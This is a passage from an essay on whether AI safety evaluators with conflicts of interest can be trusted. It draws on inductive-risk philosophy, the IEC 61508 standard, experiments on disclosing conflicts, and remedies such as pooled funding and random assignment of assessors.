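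If she clears only 20% of dangerous systems, her clearance is slightly better evidence than the independent evaluator's, despite her conflict of interest. If she clears 97% of them, she is as likely to clear a dangerous system as a safe one, so her report is no evidence either way. A finding against her interest loses its extra weight well before her clearance rate for dangerous systems reaches 97%. If she clears 80% of them, the probability of danger after an adverse report from her is 43%, compared with 47% after one from the independent evaluator.

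As long as she clears safe systems at least as often as dangerous ones, her clearance can't raise the probability of danger above the initial 10%. A reader who is unsure how reliable she is can therefore put that probability somewhere between about 2% and 10%, unless she is more reliable than anyone in the examples. Whether the difference matters depends on how much harm a dangerous system could do. A supporter of the condition view in effect tells the reader to stay at 10%, which is right only if her report carries no information.

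Someone who holds the evidence view could tell him to average over the possible rates. If he thinks 20% and 97% are equally likely, the average is 58.5%, and a clearance leaves the probability of danger at 6.3%. That calculation is correct for a single report, but the result is only as reliable as his reasons for weighting the two rates equally. Another reader could reasonably weight them differently and get a different answer, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

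In principle, someone could estimate the rate better by giving the evaluator 20 systems known to be dangerous, without telling her which they are, and counting how many she clears. An evaluator who misses 20% of dangerous systems would clear about four of them, and one who misses 60% would clear about twelve. If clearing eight or more were taken to indicate the higher rate, the test would misclassify either evaluator less than 4% of the time. But someone else would first have to establish that the 20 systems were dangerous, by a method more reliable than hers. She would also have to believe that each was an ordinary job with a future contract at stake, since otherwise the test would measure her skill without the effect of the conflict.

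## Do higher stakes demand more independence?

A 6.4% chance of danger may be tolerable if the worst an AI system could do is lose someone's files, but not if it could help kill thousands of people. So a reader who has worked out the probability still doesn't know whether the system is safe enough to release. An evaluator who writes "safe enough" has answered that question for the reader, and the answer depends partly on values.

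### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner made the classic case that higher stakes demand stronger evidence in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

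Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. For example, a toxicologist who tests at the 5% significance level will wrongly report an effect in about one in 20 tests of harmless chemicals. She can reduce these false alarms by choosing a stricter level, but she will then miss more harmful chemicals.

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and examined slides of the livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the female rats' slides three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the American environmental regulator, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.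 The tumour counts differed even though the slides were the same. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still couldn't agree, so they voted. Their re-evaluation led Maine to relax its regulation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. If she calls every borderline growth cancerous, industry may have to pay for needless regulation. Hiding which rats received dioxin doesn't solve the problem, because pathologists could recognise the other liver damage that higher doses caused. The paper industry's involvement doesn't prove that its pathologists favoured the industry, since they also used newer categories. Two honest pathologists could read the same slides differently just because they disagreed about which mistake was worse.

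A bigger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats, with 50 in each group, already cost roughly $3 million. Groups of 50 are too small to detect some effects that matter to regulators. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, there would be a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 rats got cancer from it.

Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence to require but are not themselves evidence, and she supports precautions against scientists seeing what they want to see. A conflict of interest can distort both an expert's reading of the evidence and her value judgements. An engineer with a bonus at stake may underestimate a danger, or she may estimate it correctly but be too ready to call it acceptable.

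### Could experts report only probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should say how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act. A doctor who may inoculate a child and a vet who may inoculate a monkey both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine contains active virus, but the doctor needs to be surer that it doesn't. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both of them well, but if she gives them a probability, each can decide whether to use it.

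This arrangement would also keep a conflicted evaluator from building the company's tolerance for risk into her verdict, though the conflict could still distort her estimate of the probability.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2.4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2.4%, so she must already have decided that her evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. That seems right, because someone can be 90% confident that it will rain without accepting any theory about her confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that the lack of one might be fatal.

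In practice, someone decides how to count the borderline rat liver slides before anyone calculates the probability that a dose causes cancer. The people who use that probability never see those decisions. People who test AI systems make similar choices when they score the answers.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that experts can avoid this by being more open about what they don't know. They can analyse the data under each plausible reading and report the whole range of results. They can also weaken their claims until those claims are as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His model is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability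 distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. Betz favours this approach because he wants elected institutions, not a handful of experts, to decide which risks are worth taking.

In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another moral judgement. Betz answers that experts can always hedge their claims further, in the extreme case by admitting complete ignorance, until the claims are no longer open to any doubt that would matter to a decision.

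This answer works in principle, but heavily hedged statements may be of little use. "It is possible that this system is dangerous" is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is also true of almost every powerful system. An interested party can also exploit hedging. Betz gives "We have not been able to refute, that …" as one example of suitably cautious wording. An evaluator who had barely tested the system could truthfully write that she had not been able to refute the claim that it was safe.

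Betz's suggestion that experts report a range is more helpful. The evaluator could score every borderline answer both ways and publish both totals. If the system passed either way, it wouldn't matter which kind of mistake she was more willing to risk in scoring those answers.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument from inductive risk applies. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they must report their results. John (2015) takes the argument to be about what scientists owe their audience, and thinks it doesn't apply when they address the public. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal Bayesian scientist wouldn't need to make value judgements, though she sometimes should. Hatchwell, in *Individual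 values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply. An evaluator with a few weeks and a limited budget is far from an ideal Bayesian, so she should probably report a probability where she can and say how her scoring choices affected it.

### When is a clearance good enough?

Even if the evaluator reports only a probability, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. Jeffrey uses a standard rule: weigh each outcome by its probability, and choose the action with the higher total. Suppose that releasing a safe system brings a benefit *B*, releasing a dangerous one costs *L*, and keeping either off the market brings nothing. If the probability of danger is *p*, release is worthwhile when

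(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

With the error rates invented earlier, the probability of danger was 2.4% after a clearance from an independent evaluator and 6.4% after one from a conflicted evaluator. Whether that difference affects the decision depends on *L*.

| Harm if the system is dangerous | Release only if probability of danger is below | After independent clearance (2.4%) | After conflicted clearance (6.4%) |
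|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 12*B* | 7.7% | Release | Release |
| *L* = 32*B* | 3.0% | Release | Don't release |
| *L* = 99*B* | 1.0% | Don't release | Don't release |

The company may have a very different threshold. Suppose that *L* is 32*B*, and the company would receive the whole benefit but bear only a tenth of the harm. Its threshold is then *B*/(*B* + 3.2*B*), or about 24%. It would gain on average by releasing the system after either clearance. It would even gain by releasing a system that nobody had evaluated, since only 10% of systems are dangerous. If it also received only a tenth of the benefit, its threshold would be 3%, the same as the public's.

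An interest can therefore distort an evaluator's threshold for acceptable risk without distorting her findings. Suppose she honestly puts the probability of danger at 10%, adopts her client's threshold without thinking about it, and writes that the risk is acceptable. A legislator who assumes she means below 3% will greatly underestimate the danger, although she has made no mistake about the system. He could check all her tests and find nothing wrong, so he would do better to ask her for the probability.

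In this example, independence becomes more valuable as the potential harm grows, but only up to a point. Out of 1,000 systems, releasing those the independent evaluator clears is worth 810*B* − 20*L*, and releasing those the conflicted evaluator clears is worth 873*B* − 60*L*. When *L* is below about 1.6*B*, the conflicted evaluator gives the better result because she holds back fewer safe systems. When *L* is 12*B*, the independent evaluator's clearances are worth 570*B* and the conflicted evaluator's 153*B*, so independence is worth 417*B*. At 32*B*, releasing nothing is better than relying on the conflicted evaluator, and independence is worth 170*B*. At 99*B*, releasing nothing is better than relying on either evaluator, so independence is worth nothing.

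At very high stakes, the decision-maker needs stronger evidence, and one independent evaluator may not provide enough. If two independent evaluators with unconnected errors both cleared a system, and the company couldn't hide any adverse reports, the probability of danger would fall to about 0.5%. That would justify release even when *L* is 99*B*.

This calculation assumes that the conflicted evaluator's error rates don't change as the potential harm increases. They may rise, because a system that could do great harm may also be worth a lot of money to its developer. This is a separate reason to want more independence when the stakes are high.

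For catastrophic risks, some people would reject the calculation and follow the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the company should never release a system that has any chance of being dangerous, so an evaluator's clearance could change the decision only if it ruled out danger completely. Jeffrey calls applying the rule everywhere an unprofitable extreme of caution. He thinks maximum caution is sometimes right, but says we lack an account of when.

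### Do stakes affect what we may believe?

In the argument so far, the stakes affect only what a decision-maker should do. Some philosophers think they also affect what the decision-maker knows or may justifiably believe, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Jason Stanley holds that whether a person knows something depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose from the actions open to them.

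In *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, Freedman (2015) applies a similar idea to testimony. Two people hear the same news report that British Airways pilots are on strike. One has no plans to travel, while the other has a ticket to London for her best friend's wedding the following weekend. Freedman thinks the report is enough to justify the first person's belief in the strike, but that the second should suspend judgement unless she finds out more. The traveller's interest in the strike, including her emotional interest, affects how much evidence she needs, although it isn't evidence for or against the strike.

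Doubts about a speaker can also raise the amount of evidence a listener needs, even when the listener has nothing at stake. Freedman describes a news vendor who tells someone the time without looking at his watch. A bystander who notices this needs more evidence than one who doesn't. When an evaluator with a conflict of interest reports on a possible catastrophe, the stakes and the conflict are therefore separate reasons for readers to look for more evidence.

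Under Fantl and McGrath's condition, a regulator may be justified in believing that the system is safe after either clearance when *L* is 12*B*. When *L* is 32*B*, she may be justified after the independent clearance but not after the conflicted one, which wouldn't make it rational to release the system. When *L* is 99*B*, neither clearance justifies the belief. This doesn't amount to the condition view, because a conflicted evaluator with low enough error rates could justify the regulator's belief, and an independent evaluator sometimes couldn't.

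Purists reply that stakes change only what people should do. On their view, the wedding guest and the person who isn't travelling are equally justified in believing there is a strike, but the guest has much more reason to ring the airline. Feldman and Conee's evidentialism, on which justification depends only on evidence, seems to imply this.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the argument from inductive risk, which they treat as pragmatic encroachment applied to science. They accept that scientists can always be wrong but deny that this makes standards of evidence arbitrary. A significance test, for instance, only helps establish that a pattern in the data is real, and scientists need several other kinds of evidence before they accept a theory that explains it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also worry that using social values to set standards of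 evidence would make it harder for scientists to agree, because disputes about values are harder to settle than disputes about evidence.

For a purist, a clearance from an assessor with a conflict of interest supports a 6.4% probability of danger whether a mistake would cost a little money or kill a million people. The regulator's estimate is equally justified in both cases, but releasing the system might be reasonable only in the first.

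Pragmatic encroachment also faces a problem about whose stakes count. Freedman takes a person's interests as given and doesn't ask whether the person cares as much as they should. So an executive who didn't care whether a dangerous system killed people would need less evidence to be justified in believing it safe than the people it might kill. His indifference would make the convenient belief easier to justify, which can't be right. A defender could count harm to other people whether or not the believer cares about it, but then justification would no longer depend on what matters to the believer.

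The purist view also has an awkward consequence, because it lets a regulator say that she knows a system is safe but won't allow its release until someone checks. A purist can answer that she is justified only in being about 94% confident that it is safe, and that she needn't claim to know it. This seems a good enough answer for risk assessment, where a probability is all she needs from the evidence. The dispute makes little practical difference here, since both sides would tell her not to allow the release when *L* is 32*B*.

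### How engineers match independence to consequences

Engineers already require more independence when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Someone has to assess whether the system is as safe as it needs to be, and the standard sets a minimum level of independence for that assessor. The levels in its 2010 edition are roughly as follows:

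| What a failure could cause | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

An independent person is someone who took no part in the work under assessment and isn't directly responsible for it, but may work for the same company. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources, and a company's own assessment body can qualify if it is separate enough. When assessors examine how engineers designed and built the system, the same scale applies, but the independence required depends on the system's "safety integrity level" instead of the consequences. The four levels specify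 how reliable the system has to be.

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the engineers have little experience with similar designs. A company that applies less independence than the minimum has to explain why.

The standard requires an independent assessor even when a failure could cause only minor injuries, but that assessor can be a colleague who depends on the developer for his salary. The requirement therefore gives the condition view little support, since such a colleague isn't independent of the interested party. The condition view could still fit the table if it required independence from the interested party only when many people might die. Its supporters would then have to explain why a colleague's assessment can justify a belief about a minor injury but not about a disaster, perhaps by appealing to pragmatic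 encroachment.

The safeguard view explains the table more simply. Independent assessment takes time and money, and it makes sense to spend more on it when a mistake could kill more people. The standard also governs what companies must do, not what anyone may believe. But the extra caution about new and complex designs fits the evidence view as well, since assessors probably have to rely more on their own judgement there, and a conflict of interest then has more scope to affect the verdict.

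The standard's levels cover only organisational independence, so they do not prevent a developer from choosing and paying its assessor. The audit firms in Gujarat were organisationally separate from the plants they inspected, so they would apparently have met even the strictest level, yet many of their readings were false.

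## Can disclosure, open evidence or opposing experts replace independence?

Independent assessors are expensive, and sometimes nobody without a stake knows enough to do the work. Institutions therefore often keep a conflicted expert and try to limit the effect of the conflict. They can make her disclose her interest, publish her evidence for others to check, or bring in another expert to argue against her. They can also change who selects and pays her, but this gives her some independence rather than substituting for it.

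### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to adopt and the most popular. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it, and that some include nothing else. Disclosure is meant to let readers discount a report when they know who paid for it. This works only if readers know how much to discount it and the expert gives the same advice she would have given without disclosing.

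Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both assumptions on 147 students. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In each of six rounds, students acting as advisers examined a jar of coins up close, knowing it held between $10 and $30. Other students, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received one adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more the closer their estimates came to the true value.

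Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator overestimated. Half of them sent their suggestions with a note in large bold type saying how they were paid, and the other half sent no note.

| Averages (the average jar held $18.16) | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
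|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values about $3 above their own private estimates when they didn't disclose the conflict, and about $7 above when they did. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and private estimate grew by only about $2.50, which might be due to chance (p = 0.11). Estimators who were told of the conflict made larger errors than those who weren't.

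However, the jars were a poor test of whether people discount advice enough. Nearly everyone underestimated the coins, so an exaggerated suggestion often moved an estimate closer to the truth, and discounting the suggestion moved it further away. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off than without it.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a follow-up without this problem. According to the dissertation, 261 people took part, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers also saw the prices of comparable houses, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it, on houses that sold for $190,000 on average. After a disclosure, estimators discounted the advice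 by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but this was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned about a third less per house. The finding that advisers exaggerate more when they disclose has since been replicated.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser who expects the listener to discount what she says may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel less obliged to be fair because the listener has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. In another of their experiments, people judged it less unethical to mislead a listener if a disclosure came first. Moral licensing could affect even an evaluator who does not intend to deceive anyone.

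### When disclosure helps

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if the adviser did not disclose her interest, and 81% took it if she did. Those who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse.

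Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make people feel pressure to follow the advice, but Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments that this pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source instead of the adviser. It probably has little effect on a legislator reading a report by an evaluator he has never met. A patient facing his doctor is more exposed to it, and a regulator who meets the same company scientists every month may be too.

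Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review three examples. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that many advisers in these experiments plainly knew their advice was wrong, so disclosure exposed them as liars. A doctor or evaluator who leans towards her funder can usually defend her judgement as reasonable, and may believe that it is.

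Cain is defending his own results here, but his objection is sound for catastrophic risks. Readers of a safety report seldom find out whether the evaluator was right, so they can't punish the evaluator for being wrong. The objection is less convincing for work where readers regularly find out, and the coin jar experiment gave disclosure little chance to work through reputation.

Disclosure rules may do more good by discouraging conflicts than by informing readers. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure could be beneficial when advisers were able to avoid the conflict. An evaluator who would have to disclose a consulting contract might turn it down. This deterrent won't help if every evaluator has to take the developer's money to do the work.

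In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin jar experiment on markets in which advisers care about their reputations. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But in such a market, the people who choose the advisers also rely on their advice. In Gujarat, the factories chose the auditors and wanted lenient ones, so competition encouraged leniency.

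### What a lay reader can do with a funding line

The philosopher of science Kevin Elliott has argued that lay readers can't make good use of disclosures. A reader can learn from a funding line that the developer paid, but not how far the money affected the evaluator's choices.

Readers may respond to features of a disclosure notice that have little to do with the expert's reliability. *Disclosures About Disclosures* reports that people discounted advice more when the notice added that the law required disclosure, apparently because they gave the adviser less credit for candour. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the harm to such advisers a "disclosure penalty".

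Some people think readers already discount industry-funded research too much. The New Republic cites an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim as evidence that scientists are biased against industry. Kesselheim asked physicians to rate reports on trials of made-up drugs, and some of the reports named industry as the funder. But a physician who trusts a sponsored report less than an otherwise identical one may be allowing for trials that the sponsor never published, so the experiment doesn't establish bias.

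Disclosure is still useful, because readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about. *Taking Financial Relationships into Account When Assessing Research* (Resnik and Elliott, 2013) defends the practice described in its title, but readers lack a simple rule for following it. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, Elliott (2014) concludes that proposed criteria for deciding which research by interested parties to believe are likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases. He thinks the risk of corruption is much more serious under some conditions than others, so not all such research deserves suspicion.

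### Evidence that anyone can check

Readers have less need to know who paid the evaluator if other people can check her work. Suppose she reports that she tried 400 prompts to get dangerous instructions out of the system and none worked. If she publishes all the prompts and answers, a biologist who has never met her can score them again. Rescoring a random sample of 30 would be enough to expose serious errors. If the evaluator had wrongly scored a tenth of the answers as harmless, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

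Readers can't tell from shared data whether an evaluator tried several scoring rules and reported the one under which the system passed. Preregistration prevents this by making her commit publicly to the tests, the scoring and the threshold before she sees any results. A public register could also stop a company from trying five evaluators and publishing only one clearance, because readers would see that four reports were missing.

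Neither measure proves that the system really gave the answers she published. Another team can find out by repeating the tests, which is replication.

A legislator can't check the evidence himself, so he still has to trust somebody, but it no longer has to be the evaluator. He can rely on the likelihood that somebody with different interests would have found a serious mistake and said so. When the evidence is complete and many people can check it, their scrutiny comes close to replacing the evaluator's independence.

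Often few people are able to check a risk report. If ten qualified teams each have a 20% chance of checking it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. With two such teams the chance falls to 36%, and both may be hoping for work from the same company.

Evidence may also be secret. According to *Trial sans Error* (Goldacre, 2013), doctors and patients systematically don't get to see the data from trials of new drugs. The New Republic recounts how the published report of a trial of the painkiller Vioxx left out heart attacks, and how the journal was slow to correct it. Even a careful reader could not have noticed the omission from the article alone. Companies have a better reason for secrecy when the evidence consists of instructions for making a weapon. They can show it to a few trusted outsiders, but the public then needs to know who chose them.

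Complete openness doesn't help if the interested party chose the wrong thing to measure. If the companies that sold drugs for irregular heartbeats had published every heart recording, anyone who reanalysed them would have confirmed that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The recordings would not have shown whether patients who took the drugs died sooner. Preregistering the trials would only have committed the researchers to the wrong measure in advance.

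The philosopher Stephen John also warns that openness can mislead the public, an argument Figdor (2023) sets out in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. John argues that many people have naive ideas about how scientists work, so they may lose trust in a sound conclusion when they see how researchers really behave. For example, they may think that scientists should never be dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to test it. Figdor replies that John's arguments fail for science journalists, through whom most of the public learns about science. She also points out that people choose among many competing sources. If so, an institution that hides its workings may lose its audience to less scrupulous rivals. In any case, John's worry concerns lay readers, while open evidence works mainly through specialists.

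### Setting experts against each other

An opposing expert might find problems that neutral checkers miss, because she has a motive to look for them. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (2013), the philosopher Biddle applies this idea to drugs. He builds on the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's 1967 proposal for a "science court" to settle scientific questions that bear on public policy.

Biddle wants a regulator such as the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold adversarial hearings on controversial drugs, including some already on the market. Two groups of advocates would argue opposing positions before a panel of judges, whose verdict could change with new evidence. The regulator would treat company scientists as advocates for their drug rather than neutral judges of it.

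According to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Editor's Pick* (2013), Biddle thinks private interests inevitably shape scientific methods, because scientists always work under uncertainty. If he is right, a regulator that looks for an expert with no interests is wasting its time, and would do better to have experts with opposing interests check each other. This also addresses a weakness of open evidence, because a critic can question the study's design, asking why the company compared its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival, or why nobody counted deaths.

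Raising questions about a risk costs much less than answering them. The company has run the trials, owns the data and can hire most of the leading specialists. One two-year study of dioxin in rats cost about $3 million, and opponents who can't afford to run a study can only point out that one is missing. A fair hearing would therefore require public money for the critics and a right to see the company's records.

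The hearings could also create false balance by making a question look evenly disputed when nearly all the evidence is on one side. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Curry, 2014), a blog post named after Biddle's paper, welcomes such hearings for climate science. The closest example Curry had seen was an American Physical Society workshop where a committee of physicists questioned six climate scientists. Three of the six, including Curry, were well-known critics of the mainstream view. Such critics make up a far smaller share of the field, so someone who saw only the workshop could easily have thought that climate scientists were evenly divided.

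Biddle limits his hearings to controversial questions, but an interested party can manufacture a controversy. In a National Academies publication, the epidemiologist David Michaels describes how fossil fuel companies funded groups to say that scientists disagreed about climate change, while the companies' own papers showed that the companies understood climate change very well. In a later paper, Biddle and Leuschner ask whether dissent can be bad for science.

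When opposing experts disagree, somebody has to judge between them. Curry describes the physicists on the committee as eminent, with no particular expertise in climate and no apparent stake in the debate. Such judges are independent, but they may be little better than other lay people at telling which specialist is right. Judges who know the subject well are more likely to have worked for one side.

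In experiments on second opinions, Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from one without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if people knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and they received both pieces of advice together. In the hearings Biddle proposes, neither side is neutral, so the judges would have no unbiased advice for comparison. His proposal therefore still requires independence, but of the judges instead of the experts.

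The FDA already uses milder forms of opposition. When an advisory committee considers a drug, FDA staff and the company usually write separate briefing documents. Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* describes a dispute over whether to replace these with a single joint document for cancer drugs, as the FDA's head of oncology wanted. Caleb Alexander, a former member of another committee, called joint documents risky and cited the experience with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. His worry makes sense, since two parties who have to agree on a text may leave out what they disagree about. Within the FDA, "Equal Voice" rules let drug reviewers appeal formally when they can't settle a disagreement informally. These arrangements are cheaper than a science court, but they leave out critics who work for neither the company nor the regulator.

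### Changing who pays and who chooses

In *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, Krimsky (2010) looks for remedies beyond transparency and notes that law, engineering and accounting have rules that manage or forbid conflicts of interest. Researchers know less about how well such rules work. Graham and colleagues (2025) say that policies other than disclosure particularly need to be evaluated.

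*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An assessor who failed one company's system would then lose no income from that company. But developers may all prefer lenient assessors, and if contributions are voluntary, they can threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

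Assigning evaluators at random prevents a developer from seeking out a lenient one. Suppose half of all evaluators have the error rates of the independent evaluator in the earlier example and half have those of the conflicted one. The probability of danger after a clearance is 6.4% if the developer always picks from the lenient half, and 4.5% if the evaluator is chosen at random. The latter figure might fall further in the long run, because being lenient would no longer bring an evaluator more work.

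Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work with the same developer. This makes it harder for the two to become close, but each new evaluator has to learn the system from scratch. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and many still filed false readings. Rotation probably does little when the company chooses the replacement.

In a back-check, a second team repeats a random sample of an auditor's readings. If the team repeats 20% of them, an auditor who invents five readings has a 67% chance of having at least one of those checked. Back-checks discourage laziness and deliberate falsehood but do less about honest bias, and they require a result that the second team can measure more or less objectively.

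Disclosure, open evidence and opposing experts don't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company being assessed. Koivula and Tlaie mention this risk, and add that evaluators who used to work for a developer may hold shares they can't yet sell. An institution could forbid evaluators to own such shares or to join a company soon after assessing it, but it would then have fewer people to choose from, because some of the technical talent comes from the developers.

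The table gives a rough judgement of how each remedy affects the ways a developer can influence a verdict. "Reveals" means readers learn of the influence but it continues.

| Remedy | Payment | Selection | Access | Publication | Future employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals | Reveals, if it lists every evaluator tried | Reveals | Reveals | Seldom reveals |
| Open evidence | Weakens | Weakens, with a public register | No effect | Closes, for whatever is open | Weakens |
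| Opposing experts | Weakens | Weakens | No effect, unless critics can demand records | Weakens | Weakens, except for judges |
| Pooled fund | Closes, for a single developer | Closes, if the fund chooses | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Random assignment | Weakens | Closes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotation | Weakens | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Back-checks | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakens |

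Access is the hardest of these problems to deal with. Even an evaluator who is paid by a fund and assigned by lottery can't test a system if the developer refuses her access. Critics and back-checkers have the same problem. Audits were compulsory for the factories in Gujarat, but where outsiders have no legal right of access, a developer can weaken any of these remedies by deciding what they see.

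## Is independence a condition of justified belief or only a safeguard?

An evaluator can remain dependent on the company whose AI system she tests even if she discloses the conflict, makes her evidence open and faces opposing experts. If independence is a condition of justified belief, a reader of her report is then not justified in believing it. If independence is only a safeguard, he may well be justified, even if a regulator would be right to insist on a different evaluator.

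### The argument for the condition view

The best case for the condition view starts from the reader's dependence on the expert:

1. A reader who can't check the evidence for a risk judgement is justified in believing it only if he has good reason to assume that the expert is reliable.
2. If the expert has a serious conflict of interest, he no longer has good reason to assume this.
3. Nothing else available to him restores that reason.
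4. Therefore, a reader who can't check the evidence isn't justified in believing the risk judgement of an expert with a serious conflict of interest.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than the view that independence is a condition of justified belief. It doesn't apply to readers who can check the evidence, or to conflicts that aren't serious.

Philosophers who think we may believe other people by default reject the first premise. Leefmann and Lesle think default trust works badly for expert testimony (*Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*). Its supporters expect hearers to watch for evidence against what they hear, but laypeople seldom know enough to recognise such evidence, and a conflict of interest is one of the few warnings they can use.

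The word "reliable" in the first premise needs care. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt (2015) imagines giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, about 40,000 of whom carry the virus. The test would detect nearly all the carriers but also give about 240,000 uninfected people a positive result, so 99.70% of its results would be correct. A fake test that always came out negative would be useless, yet 99.95% of its results would be correct.

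The evaluators in the earlier calculations show the same pattern. If one system in ten is dangerous, the independent evaluator gives the right verdict on 890 systems out of 1,000 and the conflicted evaluator on 913. Someone who cleared every system without looking would be right on 900. So the better test of an evaluator is whether she would have reported danger if there had been any, rather than how often she is right.

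The second premise is plausible for the auditors of Gujarat, who passed most of the readings that were over the legal limit. Casini and Landes (2024), in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, give a reason to doubt that it holds generally. They treat a conflict of interest as a possible cause of bias rather than a bias in itself, and point out that it can also improve a study, because companies can afford larger and better-designed trials. They prove that a favourable result from a conflicted study can support a hypothesis more strongly than the same result from an unconflicted one.

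A favourable result from a conflicted trial can be stronger evidence than one from an unconflicted trial. Suppose, hypothetically, that unconflicted trials detect 50% of drugs that work and wrongly favour 10% of drugs that don't. A favourable result is then five times as likely if the drug works. If conflicted trials detect 90% and wrongly favour 15%, their favourable results are six times as likely if the drug works. The conflict has made false positives more common, but the funding has improved detection by more than enough to compensate. If conflicted trials wrongly favoured 20%, the figure would be 4.5 and their results would be weaker evidence.

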